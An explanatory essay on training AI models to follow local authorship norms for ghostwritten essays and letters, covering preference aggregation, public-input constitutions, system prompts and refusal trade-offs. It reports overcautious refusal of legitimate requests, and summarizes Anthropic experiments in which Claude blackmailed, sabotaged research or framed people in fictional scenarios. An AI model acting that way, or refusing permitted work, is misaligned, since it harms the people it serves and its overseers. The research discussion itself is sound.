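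Kirk's team used PRISM to simulate groups of participants choosing one model for everybody. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants chose models that were better for the whole population on average than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for non-white participants. No model could have pleased most people, since participants chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when comparing it with three others.

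### Averages, majorities and separate norms

Averaging and majority rule both favor caution in the example above, which has two possible answers, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a finished essay first, an outline second and a refusal third, while the other 40 rank an outline first, a refusal second and a finished essay third.

| Answer | Average share who prefer it to another answer | Majority contests won |
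|---|---|---|
| Finished essay | 60% | 2 |
| Outline | 70% | 1 |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 |

With plenty of data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by the middle column, a voting method called the Borda count. The outline wins because it is everyone's first or second choice. Some developers instead replace each divided vote with the majority's choice before training, which amounts to ranking answers by the last column. The essay then wins, although 40% of raters like it least.

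Averaging favors compromise, which is often reasonable for a default answer, but the result is easy to distort. If the raters see four nearly identical essays instead of one, the outline's average falls to 52% and each essay gets 54%, so an essay wins even though no one has changed their mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also change the result by lying. If the 60 who want an essay pretended to like the outline least, its average would fall to 40% and the essay would win.

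If a developer records each community's norms separately, it can include both a journal that bans AI drafts and one that allows them, without either rule overriding the other. But each norm then has less data behind it, and somebody has to keep every record up to date. The developer also has to decide which groups have the authority to set a norm. An essay mill's customers might agree almost unanimously that ghostwritten coursework is fine, but they don't decide what counts as cheating at a university.

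### Public input to specifications

Two AI companies have asked the public for principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project with Anthropic, Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that the training method couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

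The researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, instead of counting total votes. If 85% of each group agreed, the statement scored 0.72, almost exactly the cutoff for inclusion. A statement supported by everyone in one group and half of the other would score only 0.50.

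The model trained on these principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about equally well on language and math tests. The tests didn't directly measure whether it followed the public's rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives some protection to a large dissenting group, but not to a small profession with its own authorship norms, because its members would be counted within one of the two groups.

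Another limit of this scoring is that it can leave the model without guidance, as it does with communities A and B. A rule favoring caution would score 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and a rule favoring writing the text would score 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, so both would fail. Both communities might, however, support a rule that models should follow the policy of the course or publication. People who disagree about AI essays can still agree on who gets to decide, so asking the public who should decide may be most useful.

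OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey that also produced the CoVal criteria. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political and sexual content. Researchers and models used these disagreements to propose changes to the specification, some of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it left disagreements between participants for later research.

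Average agreement of 80% could also hide a dissatisfied minority. The survey average would be about 80% if 85% of people agreed with the specification 85% of the time and the remaining 15% agreed only half the time.

### Who speaks for a community

A country is often too broad a category. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split almost evenly between keeping privileges for the Malay and indigenous majority (49%) and treating all groups equally (48%). But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents preferred equal treatment. A dataset that labeled all of them "Malaysian" would hide these differences between groups.

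Smaller communities have minorities too. Of the 1,000 people in the pooling example, 170 members of A don't want the cautious answer, which is more people than there are in all of B. Recording course policy would let a model serve them if they teach courses that allow AI drafts, but no community label will help it serve them if they just have different tastes.

Recruitment also affects whose norms a developer learns about. Huang's team excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. OpenAI reported that most teams in its grant program for gathering public views struggled to reach people with limited access to digital technology. Some teams also found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. People who rarely use chatbots still read condolence letters and hire graduates, so their views on authorship matter too.

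Members of one community may also answer differently depending on their role, as readers and writers did when Fang and colleagues asked them about disclosure. Averaging the two groups' answers would produce a norm that neither group holds, so the record should include each judge's role.

Whose answers should count most depends on what the developer wants to know. Institutions can say what they permit, readers can say what would mislead them, and writers know what people actually do and which rules they would find hard to follow. For example, a professor and a student may both be happy for the student to draft a recommendation letter, but the admissions committee is relying on the letter for the professor's judgment. A developer who asked only professors and students would probably record the practice as acceptable without learning whether it misleads the committee.

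## Training a model to apply the norm of the setting

After a developer asks professors, students and admissions committees about recommendation letters, the model still needs a way to use their answers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to draft a letter for a professor to sign, in a field where 60% of professors accept student drafts and 40% don't. The model could explain both views, follow this professor's own rule, or write the letter 60% of the time.

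### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define a separate aim for each of these responses.

Overton pluralism, named after the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable (the Overton window), means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. The model would tell the student that some professors welcome a draft and revise it, while others think it misleads the committee. This is useful, but the student still doesn't know what their own professor allows. Overton pluralism can also create false balance if a fringe view gets as much space as a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

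Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. If the professor's department lets students supply facts but not prose, the model prepares a list of achievements and dates. If the department allows drafts, the model writes one.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. The model would write the letter for 60 students out of 100 and decline for the other 40, regardless of who their professors were. Its response would match the professor's view only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always wrote the letter. This aim suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but not a model that has to act on one person's request.

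Where an institution has a rule, steerable pluralism is therefore the right aim, and ordinary training doesn't provide it. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models' survey answers with people's, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B after training, and it rose for the other models too. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, reply that this is mostly not a loss of diversity. They find that training removes unhelpful answers and combines information the raw model would have spread over several answers into one longer answer. Even if they are right, a model that covers more views in each answer has not learned which one applies to a particular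 department.

Researchers have also trained models directly for the Overton aim. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models trained on different communities' texts and needed another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present the range of views. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a model can present the range of views within one country or social group. Without such a test, a model's account of how Korean professors disagree about letters would be hard to trust.

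### Stating the policy in the system prompt

The simplest way to steer a model is to write the local policy into the system prompt and edit the prompt when the policy changes. This requires no retraining.

Park and colleagues tested three such prompts on a tenth of their school situations, with the same ten models. In the shortest, they told the model only that it was a teaching assistant chatbot for students and teachers. In the next, they added an instruction to keep every response safe, appropriate and relevant to education. In the longest, they also included definitions of all 28 risks in the benchmark. They gave the same definitions to separate classifiers, which are models that check the user's message and the answer and can block either one.

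| Safeguard | Harmful help, all risks | Harmful help, academic misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| Prompt naming the educational role | 37.9% | 48.0% |
| Role and safety instruction | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Role, safety instruction and definitions | 23.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier with definitions | 19.6% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard classifier with definitions | 16.2% | 12.2% |
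| ShieldGemma classifier with definitions | 11.7% | 16.9% |

A prompt that only named the educational context reduced harmful help by 3.9 percentage points. Adding a safety instruction increased the reduction to 12.3 points, and adding definitions as well increased it to 18.8. Two of the models, including Llama 3.1, gave slightly more harmful help when the prompt only named the context. A university therefore does little to control ghostwriting if it tells a model only that the model serves students.

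The wording of the policy strongly affected the classifiers' results. ShieldGemma left the rate of academic misconduct unchanged at 53.8% with its built-in rules, but reduced it to 16.9% with the definitions. The built-in rules cover general safety and don't prohibit finished essays. The third classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, has no built-in rules and applies a policy supplied by the user, so a school could presumably supply its own rule on AI drafts.

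Park and colleagues gave every classifier the benchmark's own definition of ghostwriting instead of training a model to apply the norm of the setting. That definition ignores whether a teacher allows AI drafts, so blocking permitted work would count as a success. The researchers also don't report how often the safeguards stopped legitimate requests.

Meguimtsop and Acuna checked this for research requests by testing two system prompts on eight models. One was an instruction to state, before responding, whether the request would facilitate misconduct. The other was a list of ten principles of responsible research, with an instruction not to help anyone violate them.

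| System prompt | Improper requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 2% |
| Assess the request first | 87% | 6% |
| Reminder of research principles | 86% | 4% |

The prompts helped most with requests that played down the problem and asked for the work itself, which is how people usually ask for ghostwriting. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 33% to 76% with the assessment prompt and to 71% with the reminder. The effect varied greatly between models. The assessment prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate on these requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%. A university therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on its replacement.

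Stricter models refuse more requests of every kind, so part of this improvement could come from a lower threshold for refusing. The measure d′ shows how well a model tells two kinds of request apart, separately from its general readiness to object. It was about 2.3 without a system prompt, 2.7 with the assessment and 2.8 with the reminder. The prompts therefore made the models somewhat better at telling improper requests from legitimate ones, as well as stricter.

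For the university assistant in the earlier example, with 50 improper requests out of 1,000, the reminder and the assessment would each stop about 14 more improper requests. The reminder would also stop about 19 more legitimate requests, and the assessment about 38 more.

Neither experiment shows that models can adapt to different norms, because the norms never changed. Every added instruction pushed toward caution, so a model that became more cautious across the board would do well. To test whether models respond to the norm itself, the researchers would also need to include permissive policies, as in the test with a fixed request.

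### Naming a community or showing its answers

A prompt can also include examples of how a community answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STEER-BENCH* with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. They had GPT-4o read comments from both communities and write questions that the two would answer differently. Thirteen models then tried to choose each community's answer.

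For nearly all the models, 12 examples of the community's answers on the same topic worked better than either no context or examples on other topics. But two Claude models did best with only the community's name, perhaps because their training data already covered these communities. The name alone wouldn't help with a small department whose rules have never appeared online. A university could instead add a few decided cases to its policy, such as one edited essay that it accepted and one that it rejected.

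The best models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues give human accuracy as 81%, but this seems to be Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If people chose between two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.815 would mean they agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time. The gap between people and models may therefore be wider than reported. GPT-4o wrote the expected answers, which could favor models that resemble it, and the tested models are now old.

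### Training pairs in which only the setting changes

If a model tends to ignore the policy in its prompt, a developer can train it to pay attention. Each training pair contains the same request twice, word for word, with two settings and two correct responses:

| Setting | Request | Response to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Department A lets students draft letters that the professor then revises | Draft a recommendation letter for my professor to sign | Write a draft and leave room for the professor's assessment |
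| Department B requires professors to write their own letters | Draft a recommendation letter for my professor to sign | Explain the rule and offer a list of facts for the professor |

Training on examples raises the probability that the model gives to the recorded responses. The usual penalty for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded response. A model that ignores the setting cannot distinguish the two requests, so the best it can do is give each type of response a probability of one half. Its average penalty for choosing between the two types is then ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the setting can bring that part of the penalty close to zero. Training on the pair therefore favors applying the rule, with no benefit from a fixed habit of helping or refusing.

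The model can still learn a shortcut, such as recognizing newspapers instead of reading their policies. The training data should therefore vary in the same ways as the test with a fixed request, including pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the student's nationality. The developer should also use some institutions only for testing, to check that the model can apply a rule it hasn't seen before.

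No published study seems to have trained a model this way on authorship rules. Chen and colleagues had suitable data, because GPT-4o wrote two communities' answers to the same instruction. But they trained a separate copy of each model for each community, so no copy had to learn when to switch between communities. Most copies did worse than the original model with examples in its prompt. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 56.5% after training and 60.7% with examples. For a department with a few dozen decided cases, putting some of them in the prompt is probably a better start than training a model on them.

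Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, found that steering a model with only 50 annotated samples consistently beat prompting it with a few examples or none. Steering also brought the model's answers closer to the spread of opinion in international surveys. Their tasks included detecting hate speech and misinformation, so it is unknown whether 50 samples would be enough to teach a model a profession's authorship norm.

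### Reward models that take the setting as an input

A developer who trains with preference data can add the setting to the reward model. The formula for the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b then becomes:

P(a beats b | x, s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a, s) − r(x, b, s)]))

The only addition is s, the setting. With s included, the score in the earlier pooling example could reward caution for community A and penalize it for community B, instead of rewarding it for everyone.

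The language model needs to receive the setting as well as the reward model. If only the reward model receives it, training will reward different responses to requests that are identical as far as the language model can tell, which pushes it back toward one compromise for every setting. A label such as "Department B" is useless for a department that wasn't in the training data, but the text of a new department's policy could help the model if it is similar to policies in the training data.

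Some researchers train a separate reward model for each group instead. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this for seven countries in the PRISM dataset, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They started with a general reward model and used it to score each pair of answers that people in a country had compared. They mostly kept the pairs where the scores conflicted with the participants' choices, since these should show what is distinctive about the country. They then gave less weight to the pairs with the strongest conflict, in case these reflected mistakes or extreme views.

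On a small reward model, this raised the accuracy of predicting people's choices from 58.6% to 63.4%, where guessing would get about 50%. Ordinary training on all of a country's data had already reached 62.1%. On a larger model, accuracy started at 62.6%, and the best version, which used only the weighting, reached 63.0%. In a separate comparison with national surveys, the small model's average similarity score rose from 83.0 to 89.7. That average covers only four countries, which Oh and colleagues chose because their method had already worked best there, and the score for Australia fell slightly. Country may be a weak guide to what a person prefers, as it was for the students who judged Alice's use of AI.

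The weighting would also work badly for authorship norms. In its simplest form, when the group and the general model disagree on a pair, the pair's weight is the general model's odds that people would choose the group's answer. If a faculty prefers that a model decline to write coursework, and the general model gives that answer only a 5% chance, the pair's weight is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. It counts about a twentieth as much as a pair for which the general model gives both answers equal odds. The weighting is meant to filter out noise, but here it would mostly remove the faculty's rule. A large disagreement with the public is no reason to doubt the recorded preference when the institution has clearly stated its policy.

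Other systems learn about individuals. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes inferring a persona from a user's earlier choices and using it to personalize a reward model. This could capture someone's taste in prose, but it is a risky way to decide what help is allowed. A professor who always chose finished drafts for newspaper columns would seem to want one for a medical paper too, even though the journal has different rules.

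### Training on reasons

Pairs and scores mark which response is right without giving the reason. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compares training with and without explanations. The tests are fictional scenarios, unrelated to authorship, in which Claude works on its own toward a goal and gets an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

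The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then created new examples using a temporary system prompt with instructions to value things like transparency and established rules, which they removed before training. These examples contained more discussion of ethics, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant's actions were acceptable in both sets, so most of the improvement must have come from how it responded. However, the temporary prompt may have changed more than the assistant's reasons, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate their effect.

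A third dataset had no such scenarios and instead showed users asking for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced. Claude drafted a response, compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's specification for Claude, and rewrote it. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to around 1%, about as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasons did. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

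In Anthropic's experiment, training a model on advice changed how it acted. This is encouraging for ghostwriting because models often condemn a request when asked for their opinion and then fulfill it anyway. A developer could write similar conversations about authorship, such as one in which a professor asks whether to let a student draft a recommendation letter. A good response would explain that the committee is relying on the professor's judgment, so the professor has to supply the assessment even if the student lists the facts. A model that learned this reason might also apply it to a reference for a tenant or a nurse, which a record containing only "recommendation letter: decline" wouldn't cover.

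But blackmail is wrong in every scenario, so the right choice is the same in all of Anthropic's examples. Authorship examples would have to explain why a model should write a text in one setting and decline to write the same text in another. Nobody has shown that training on reasons works as well when the right choice depends on the setting.

Teaching a model the reasons for rules can also lead it to override a legitimate one. The New York Times bars AI drafting even when every idea belongs to the contributor. A model that had learned only that readers want the contributor's own argument might decide that the ban doesn't apply in that case. The training examples should also explain that the newspaper is entitled to decide what it publishes. Similarly, Anthropic's most effective temporary prompt told the assistant to object openly to rules it found unjust but to leave the final decision to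 people.

Correct responses don't prove that a model has learned the intended reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models applying organizations' own policies, found that in one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organization's decision process. A developer could test whether a model has learned the reasons by changing one relevant fact. For example, a department might ban student drafts because students exaggerate, then start checking every claim. A model that understood the reason should point out that the ban may no longer be needed, but still follow it until the department changes it.

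Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught models the constitution's content better than conversations did, which suggests that documents could also teach how authorship works in medicine or law. However, rules trained into a model this way would be harder to update than rules in a prompt.

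### Stereotypes

A model that has learned to adapt to settings may also adapt to things that only look like settings, such as the language of a request. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe. One of the tasks in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has this problem built in. Models are supposed to adopt either a specific perspective or the majority view of a demographic group, and a model that does the second task perfectly will ignore every minority within the group.

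Wu and Bodhwani propose a check for whether steering makes a model more accurate or only different. It measures how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers before and after someone names the group:

improvement = distance before − distance after

Suppose that 70% of editors in a field accept AI polishing. A model with no context predicts 50%, so it is off by 20 points. After being told the field, it predicts 95% and is off by 25 points, so the improvement is −5 points. The model moved in the right direction, but it overestimated the field's tolerance so much that its prediction became less accurate.

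They also recommend including questions where groups hardly differ, since a model that invents differences there is relying on a stereotype. For authorship, pairs of questions that change only the student's nationality or language would work.

### Rules that change

Training can also leave a model with an outdated norm, which would be a problem with rules as short-lived as FAccT's 2026 ban on AI-generated text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models should keep learning as norms change, and suggests community discussions as one way to track the changes. It also warns that later training can reduce a group's varied opinions to the majority's, so frequent updates could erase dissent if developers aren't careful.

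Written rules are easier to handle, because the developer can train the model to read and apply a policy but keep the policy itself in the prompt or in a dated database. Training pairs could include the old and new versions of one rule, so that the model learns to follow the version it receives even when it has memorized another. Unwritten customs are harder to keep current, because no institution announces when they change and someone has to repeat the surveys.

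### Norms that a user merely asserts

As a model gets better at following stated norms, users can get more from it by misstating them. A student who writes "my professor allows AI drafts" may be telling the truth, but a model trained only on accurate descriptions of settings won't have learned to doubt the claim. Steerable models also need limits on what they can be steered toward, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, and someone has to choose those limits.

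Ordinary safety training could teach a model the wrong lesson about authorship norms. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers kept users' harmful requests the same but varied the system prompts, some of which described circumstances that would make helping acceptable. This training modestly improved behavior in the blackmail and sabotage tests. The approach makes sense for requests that are harmful regardless of the stated circumstances, but a lecturer's permission really does make an AI draft acceptable. A model that had learned to distrust all such permission would refuse work that the course allows.

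The training data should record each norm and who stated it. In some examples, a university's system prompt could ban AI drafts while the user claims an exception. The model should follow the ban unless the prompt lets lecturers make exceptions and gives the model a way to confirm them. In other examples, the system prompt could come from an essay-writing business that declares ghostwritten coursework acceptable. The model shouldn't treat that declaration as permission, because the business has no authority over a university's rules.

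## Choosing a response when the setting is unclear

A model that follows every rule it receives can still lack guidance on how to respond, because many requests come without a rule. For example, a user might ask for 800 words, in their own voice, on what they learned from failure, and include notes about a café that closed after a year. The notes give the model a real failure to write about, but they don't show whether the text is a newspaper column, a graded reflection or an admissions essay.

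The model could write the text, write it and add a note about disclosure, ask what it is for, coach the user through an outline, or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the user's setting is to forbid a finished text and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Clues to the setting

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt from a university tutoring service | Coursework under the university's rules | Students may also use the service for job applications |
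| Pasted marking criteria | Assessed work, sometimes with the AI policy attached | A teacher may be trying out the assignment |
| The sender's account of the purpose | Whatever the sender states | Lying costs nothing |
| Topic and length | Failure is a common admissions topic, but 800 words is over the Common App's limit | Columns and reflections can have the same topic and length |
| Language or country | Very little about the rule | It invites stereotypes |

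A clue is informative if it turns up much more often with forbidden requests than with permitted ones. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people who send this request are in a setting that forbids a finished text. If 20% of those 15 people paste in marking criteria, and only 1% of the other 85 do, then about 78% of the requests with marking criteria are forbidden. These figures are invented, since the real ones would vary by service.

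The sender's own account can be just as informative, but it is easier to game. Suppose half of the 85 say truthfully that the text is for work, and a tenth of the 15 say so falsely. Only 3.4% of the people who make this claim are then in a setting that forbids the text. But if students learn that mentioning work gets them an essay, and half of the 15 start doing it, the figure returns to 15% and the claim no longer helps the model tell the settings apart. A system prompt is less vulnerable to this because the user doesn't write it.

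### The costs of being wrong

Let p be the probability that the setting forbids a finished text. Suppose that wrongly writing assessed work does 4 units of harm and wrongly refusing a legitimate request does 1. The average harm is then 4p for writing and 1 − p for declining, so writing does less harm on average when 4p < 1 − p, which is when p is below 20%.

Asking a question takes some of the sender's time, which we can count as a loss of, say, 0.3. If the sender answers truthfully, the model can then do the right thing, so there is no further loss. Asking is better than writing when 4p is more than 0.3, which means p is above 7.5%. It is better than declining when 1 − p is more than 0.3, which means p is below 70%. The model should therefore ask when p is between 7.5% and 70%.

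| What the model knows | Chance that the text is forbidden | Cost of writing | Cost of asking | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender says it is for work | 3.4% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Nothing beyond the request | 15% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| The sender pasted marking criteria | 78% | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Other costs move these limits a long way:

| Change to the example | Write | Ask | Decline |
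|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 7.5% | 7.5% to 70% | Above 70% |
| Wrongly writing costs 1 | Below 30% | 30% to 70% | Above 70% |
| Wrongly writing costs 20 | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 70% | Above 70% |
| A question costs 0.6 | Below 15% | 15% to 40% | Above 40% |
| A question costs 0.9 | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |
| Half of the people with a forbidden use lie | Below 15% | 15% to 23% | Above 23% |

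Lying weakens the case for asking more than anything else. If half of the people with a forbidden use lie, asking still carries a 0.3 penalty for everyone but identifies only the other half. If more than 62.5% of them lie, asking is never the best choice.

The numbers assigned to each harm are value judgments. A university might think 4 is too low for a ghostwritten assignment, because it also harms the other students on the course. The harm of a refusal could be far greater than 1 for someone who struggles to write in a second language and needs a letter to a landlord by tomorrow.

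Adding coaching as an option changes the results more than any of these adjustments. Suppose an outline with comments carries a loss of 0.5 for a sender who could have had a finished text, and no loss for one who couldn't, because the course allows that much help. The loss from coaching is then half the loss from declining at every value of p, so a flat refusal is never the best choice. The model should write the text when p is below 7.5%, ask when it is between 7.5% and 40%, and coach when it is above 40%. This fits the admissions rules of UCAS and Notre Dame, which allow brainstorming but not drafting, and the school benchmark in which the model with the fewest failures never refused outright. Coaching doesn't work for a course that bans all AI help.

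A reminder about disclosure burdens the user even less. Suppose reading it is a burden of 0.05, and one in ten people who must disclose AI help do so only because of the reminder. If each of them avoids a harm of 4 on the same scale, the model should include the reminder whenever the chance that the setting requires disclosure is above 12.5%.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has its models rank instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the business that deploys the model, then the user's. In one example, a business has told the model to tutor a ninth grader in algebra with hints instead of solutions. When the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the right response is another hint. A university that deploys a writing assistant can likewise tell it not to write finished essays, and a student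 can't lift that ban by asking.

Where no such instruction exists, the model should assume good intentions and refuse only when a higher-ranking rule requires it. If a request has both an innocent and a guilty reading, the model should generally choose the innocent one. This favors writing in response to the bare request about failure.

The document's two pieces of advice about asking questions are hard to combine here. Under its guidance on uncertainty, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For example, if a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should first ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card isn't much use. But the section on illicit behavior forbids asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

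If breaking a course policy counts as illicit, OpenAI forbids the question that the arithmetic supports. There are decent reasons for the ban. Asking the question implies suspicion of honest users, and dishonest ones soon learn what to answer. A model can avoid most of the conflict by asking who will read the text. It needs this information to write well, and the answer will often reveal the setting.

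The document's sections on the chain of command, illicit behavior, honesty and clarifying questions have no rule on ghostwriting or assessed work. In the closest example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model should decline and offer to help with the claim instead. But that is forgery, because the doctor hasn't agreed to it, while a ghostwriter's client signs their own name. The document also includes an instruction to stay within local law, which might matter in England, where selling contract cheating is a crime.

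OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which summarize revisions up to August 18, 2026, don't mention ghostwriting either. A December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, many of whom have homework, but its summary is about dangers such as self-harm and substance misuse.

Suppose a student says that the course bans AI and asks for the essay anyway. On one reading of the Model Spec, the student has stated an illicit aim, so the model should decline and suggest other help. On another, a course policy is a private rule, and the model has no grounds to refuse. Leading models disagreed about whether many answers complied with OpenAI's specification, so they would probably disagree about how to answer this student too. A worked example in the Spec could settle which reading is correct, though it wouldn't guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*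 (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Students who go elsewhere

Declining to write a student's essay prevents cheating only if the student doesn't get it from another model. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*Relying on LLMs*, 2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six computer science instructors, and had the students annotate their own chat logs. Eleven students said that when they used models for writing, they mainly had them generate the text, which they generally copied with minor edits. Three said they would switch to another model if one refused to write an essay. Five of the six instructors strongly opposed submitting generated writing, even if the student had edited it or combined several models' answers.

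Switching is clearly easy, but three students' statements about what they would do aren't enough to estimate how often people switch. One student already gave the same prompt to several models and merged the results, partly because this slightly lowered the score from AI detectors. Lin and colleagues also cite research showing that students get around ChatGPT's "study mode", which guides them instead of supplying answers, by returning to the standard mode.

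The case for declining is weaker when students who are turned away get the essay elsewhere. If 30% of them do, declining prevents only 70% of the harm. In the example without questions or coaching, the model should then write the essay when p is below about 26%, instead of 20%. If 90% do, the limit rises to 71%.

Developers should be careful with the argument that refusing is pointless because a student can switch to another model. It holds only if other models comply, and if every developer accepted it, no model would decline and each developer could blame the others. A refusal that explains the rule may also help a student who didn't know about it, and that student has no reason to switch.

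The way a model declines to write an essay may affect which students stop using it. Three students who started from an outline were open to guidance instead of a finished essay, though one wanted guidance only for important work such as publications. Lin and colleagues recommend that models withhold finished essays by default but use empathy and game-like interaction to keep students from leaving. This recommendation comes from interviews and would need a trial with students who can easily switch to another chatbot.

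### A tutor with a known rule

A university can remove much of the uncertainty by running its own AI tutor. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, which a large American university built for an undergraduate Python course. It uses a Llama 3 model and looks things up in the course materials. After a redesign, it is meant to give hints before answers and avoid solving homework, and instructors can adjust it. PeteChat doesn't have to estimate p for a homework question, because the course already has rules on what help is allowed.

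The researchers analyzed conversations from the fall of 2025, before they added these restrictions. Students asked for a direct answer in 10 of 142 messages (7.0%) and tested the tutor's limits in 19 (13.4%). In homework conversations, they tested its limits in 11 of 50 messages (22%). The tutor sometimes gave full solutions. Because the messages came from only 31 conversations, a few persistent students could account for much of this.

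These figures are about code, so they can't be used to set the value of p for essays. They do suggest that a tutor would be wrong to treat every student as a cheat, since in most messages, even close to deadlines and exams, students neither asked for an answer nor tested the limits. Li and colleagues report no results from after the redesign, so it is unknown whether the restrictions helped students learn or led them to use ChatGPT.

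### Who carries the duty

The user who signs the text has the clearest responsibility for it. They know the setting, claim authorship and get the credit, while the model has only a few lines to go on. OpenAI's documents tend to support this view. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and it calls the misuse of information that also has good uses "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". In its 2026 account, OpenAI adds that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what will happen to its answer. The company also says that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for everyone.

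Ignorance of the rules is no excuse when the user has supplied them, though. If a student pastes in a policy that bans AI drafts and then asks the model for a draft, a human ghostwriter with the same information would be at fault for writing it. English law punishes businesses that sell essays and leaves universities to discipline the students. A developer who trains a model to write such essays also affects far more people than someone who writes one for a friend, because the training in effect sets a policy for millions of students.

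The institution has duties as well, because nobody else can make its rule clear or change what it assesses. Lin and colleagues report that some instructors now grade students' prompts and records of how they used AI. The computer science conference STOC asks authors to explain their papers on video. If a university sets a take-home essay, bans AI in a document few students read, and never checks whether students used it, it has left enforcement to chatbots. But better checks take up teachers' time and burden honest students, and for a condolence letter there is usually no institution to set a rule.

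A student can be fully to blame for cheating while the developer is also to blame for a model that knowingly helped, so blaming one more does not mean blaming the other less. A sensible approach is to divide responsibility by what each party knows and controls. Users are responsible for the claim they sign and for what they tell the model, and institutions for stating a rule that a student can find and paste into a chat. Developers are responsible for what the model does with the information it has, and for any facts it makes up. The developer therefore bears little blame when someone lies to the model, but a good deal when the model ignores a policy included in the conversation.

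### Local custom and misled readers

All of this assumes that local rules deserve to be followed. The argument for following them is that professions and communities have worked out their own customs, and a technology company has no standing to overrule them. The opposing view is that misleading a reader who relies on authorship is wrong whatever the local custom.

The second view allows more variety than it seems to. It accepts a president's use of a speechwriter, since few listeners believe that presidents write alone. Defenders of local norms can reply that this concedes most of the argument, because listeners learn from custom to expect a speechwriter. Someone who thinks that every politician writes every word is mistaken, but nobody has cheated them.

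Supporters of the universal view can give a good answer, that readers don't learn of a custom just because writers share it. Suppose every professor in some field thought it normal to sign trial reports written by drug companies. The signatures would still mislead doctors, who might then prescribe a worse drug. Everyone who accepted the custom would benefit from it, but the people who rely on the signatures never agreed to it.

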